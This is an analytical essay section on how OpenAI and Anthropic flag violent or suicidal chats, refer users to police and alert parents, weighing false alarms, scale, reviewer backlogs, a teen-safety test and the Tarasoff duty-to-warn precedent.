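OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a case reaches the police. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. If the investigation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

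On 30 October 2026 the company announced several milder responses in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, to begin rolling out within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) goes through the post measure by measure. Together with the existing referrals, they form a graded response:

| Response | What sets it off | What a false alarm may do |
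|---|---|---|
| More conservative answers | Warning signs of possible violence in recent chats | Give a novelist a vaguer answer |
| Ending the chat | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | Cut off a conversation that was calming the user down |
| Pausing the account | Several chats ended for that reason | Take ChatGPT away for a time |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Bring police to a harmless person's home |

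(OpenAI also bans accounts for violating its policy on violent activity, but a ban responds to a violation and not to a precursor.)

The first response is easy to defend because it takes little from an innocent user and withholds information that a dangerous one could misuse. Ending a chat is harder to judge. A monitor that holds an unsent email pauses the harm the email could do, but ending a chat leaves the user as dangerous as before. It also ends ChatGPT's attempts to calm the user and suggest help, which the April post describes as part of its job. OpenAI says it is developing these interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention. Randomly assigning chats either to end or to continue more cautiously would show which works better.

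Pausing an account after several ended chats has the same weakness as auto mode's limit on repeated blocks, because false alarms can cluster. A crime writer whose chats look like a fixation could trigger the same rule repeatedly. Bot Mutiny points out that the post does not define "warning signs", so users cannot tell how close they are to the threshold.

Two of the October measures do not depend on warning signs. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems. These limits cannot wrongly single anyone out, but every student with an honest question about these subjects will get a somewhat less complete answer.

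#### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, observes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI also gave no breakdown by place or outcome, though it linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference. With two known successes in 200, the precision could be 1% or 90%, depending on what police found in the other cases.

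OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The most useful figures would be how often police found a weapon or a plan, how often they found nothing, and how many people attacked somebody after the company reviewed their chats and decided not to refer them.

### Why scale makes this so hard

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.01% of them each week, that would be 120,000 people. Reading each case for five minutes would take 10,000 hours a week, or 250 full-time reviewers.

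Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" must review millions of messages and "cannot keep up". If the team falls behind, better detection software won't help much, because messages flagged on time still wait for review. Lower detection thresholds could lengthen the delay by flagging more messages.

Suppose, for illustration, that 120 users in a given week are on their way to serious violence and that the software flags 90% of them. The 108 correct flags would be mixed with 120,000 false ones, so only about 0.09% of flags would be correct. Three rounds of review, each keeping 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, would leave 79 dangerous people and 120 harmless ones. As with layered monitors for agents, this assumes that each round's mistakes are independent, but a convincing piece of fiction that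 fools the first reviewer may well fool the third.

The threshold rule gives a strange result at this scale. If an attack does $100 million of harm, a referral averts 20% of it on average, and a needless police visit does $10,000 of harm, then a referral is justified when the probability of an attack is above 0.05%. Even the raw flags meet that threshold, so under the rule OpenAI would report about 120,000 people a week, or more than six million a year.

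The mistake is to treat r, the share of harm averted, as fixed. Police who receive 120,000 reports a week can give each one a phone call at most. If that lowers r from 20% to 2%, the threshold rises tenfold, to 0.5%, and the raw flags no longer meet it. Each referral takes police time that others need, so a company cannot set its threshold by considering each case alone. False reports would also make officers slower to act on true ones, as false alarms did in the laboratory.

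### Anthropic's referrals

In August 2026 a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He wrote this on a Friday afternoon, and the company notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to local reporting recounted in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Whatever he intended, almost four days is a long delay after a threat from someone who claims to have a rifle already.

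The following month, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and a day later that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring picked up the messages, a human review team read them, and Anthropic told the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home without incident and that she faces a felony charge under a law against written threats of mass shootings. According to the sheriff, she said she uses AI like a "diary".

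*Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes a third case, which reached the FBI. Anthropic shared the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, and the resulting police operation found no dangerous materials. We can't tell from any of these cases whether an attack was coming. Finding no weapon makes a false alarm more likely, but some people who make threats get a weapon later.

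The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports this year over threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. When it is the target, Anthropic seems to act on weaker evidence than OpenAI required in June 2025. That may be sensible, since a company can warn its own guards and knows where the target works. This lower threshold would be harder to defend if people outside the company got less protection, though the Florida referral suggests that Anthropic reports threats against others too.

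Brinsa argues that Anthropic publishes no threshold for sharing users' data with police. The company's privacy policy allows it to do so when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Users can learn from the policy what the company may do, but not how likely the harm has to be, who decides or how fast. Brinsa objects that nobody outside the company can see how it decides, but does not think Anthropic should have stayed quiet in the San Francisco and Florida cases.

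OpenAI publicly describes its threshold as "imminent and credible". But it used much the same phrase before and after a change that, according to O'Leary, would reverse its decision on Van Rootselaar's account. Because the wording fits both decisions, it doesn't constrain the company much. Outsiders would learn more from anonymised examples of cases just above and just below the threshold, and OpenAI has promised some examples in its first report.

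### The test of parental alerts

When a user may be at risk of suicide, OpenAI mainly offers crisis resources and encourages the user to seek help. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager may also get an alert if software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversations and receives only the information needed to support the teenager's safety.

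Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested these protections before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes more than 4,000 prompts. The testers ran one set in July and early August, then repeated it after the launch on the same kinds of account.

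ChatGPT sent parents no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. It sent alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In one set of 450 prompts, it sent two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource.

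Dividing two by 251 gives a catch rate of under 1%, but this is an unfair measure of the system because one alert can cover a conversation of many prompts, and a message that calls for a helpline number does not always call for a message to a parent. The result from the new accounts is more worrying, since an hour of explicit talk about suicide should set off any useful alarm.

Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI objects that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours while OpenAI checks that the adult is the parent. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in under an hour. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but "several hours" could easily be longer than that. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier, with no sensitive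 history, would settle the matter.

The testers infer that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. A monitor that adds up evidence should respond to both. With CUSUM, a single message that is far more typical of a crisis than of ordinary chat can push the total over the threshold immediately. If the testers are right, the system is suited to detecting slow deterioration but would work poorly for a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis.

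#### Missed helpline messages

The testers also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals they considered warranted. A crisis referral here means pointing the teenager to outside help, not to the police. OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s over the period. Both can be true, because ChatGPT could show more helplines overall and still omit them from conversations that warrant them.

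Missing a quarter of the cases that call for a helpline number may be the clearest failure in the test, because it is hard to explain as caution about false alarms. A needless alert to a parent can damage a teenager's trust, and can do more harm if the parent is causing the distress, but a reader can simply ignore a needless helpline number. Giving the number is therefore justified even when the probability of harm is very low.

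The test has limits as evidence about real families. The testers wrote the prompts to look like a crisis, so the test did not measure how often harmless conversations would trigger alerts. The Institute takes funding from industry, including some makers of the products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control.

### Should companies report sooner?

The argument for a lower referral threshold starts with the irreversible loss of eight lives at Tumbler Ridge. Supporters include the Canadian ministers, the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 and, for cases like that one, OpenAI itself. They can also argue that the danger was foreseeable, since the company's reviewers discussed it. But the evidence is a single case, and a lower threshold would apply to everyone whose chats look similar.

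A better reason to involve police early is that they can often find out whether a user owns a gun or has a record of violence, which a chatbot company cannot easily do. A referral is a way to gather more evidence if police only run those checks, but it becomes a severe response if it ends in an armed visit or an arrest. Companies could say in the referral how confident they are and what they don't know.

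Privacy weighs against this. O'Leary wrote of protecting the vast majority of users, who use the tools responsibly, and people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. The scale argument supports this objection, because nearly all the people a looser detector flags will be harmless. But privacy is lost in stages. Software already scans many conversations, reviewers read some of them, and a referral exposes one person's words to the state. A company could flag more conversations for review and still refer few.

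Contact with the police can be harmful even when nobody is charged. The man in San Francisco and the man in South Korea both came to the attention of the authorities over chats that may have been empty talk. A police visit can't be undone, whereas OpenAI can restore a banned user's account on appeal.

People may also stop seeking help. Someone who has violent thoughts may not tell a chatbot about them for fear of a police visit. The company would then get no warning, and the person would lose any benefit from the conversation. After the arrest, the Florida sheriff said, "You are never truly anonymous," which may deter people from confessing violent thoughts as well as from making threats. This objection is plausible, but there is little data to support it so far. Researchers could test it by asking users what they would tell a chatbot under different reporting policies, or by tracking how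 sensitive conversations change after a well-publicised arrest.

#### How a therapist's duty differs

Psychotherapists have faced this conflict for half a century. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist may meet this duty by warning the victim or telling the police. Other American states have since adopted different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

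That case shows that a referral can fail to prevent harm. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and the psychologist told the campus police. They detained the man briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

The court's test was serious danger, which is looser than OpenAI's test of imminent risk. But its ruling concerned an intended victim, and California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Descriptions of gun violence with no named target might not meet that standard, so the therapist's duty is weaker support for reporting Van Rootselaar than it first appears.

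A therapist is also in a much better position to judge than a reviewer at OpenAI, who reads a stranger's words and has to decide without asking a question. Therapists know their patients, can ask what they meant, and can arrange another appointment or a hospital assessment before calling anyone. They see perhaps a few dozen people, many of whom came because something was wrong, so the base rate is far higher than among 1.2 billion users.

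One way to narrow the gap is to alert somebody who knows the user. In April OpenAI announced a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, who can be notified when the user may need support. A friend can tell a dark joke from a crisis more easily than a reviewer can, and a mistaken phone call from a friend does little damage. But the user has to choose the contact in advance, and people planning violence have little reason to do so. Alerting relatives is not always safe either. At Tumbler Ridge, the attacker's mother and half-brother were the first two people to die.
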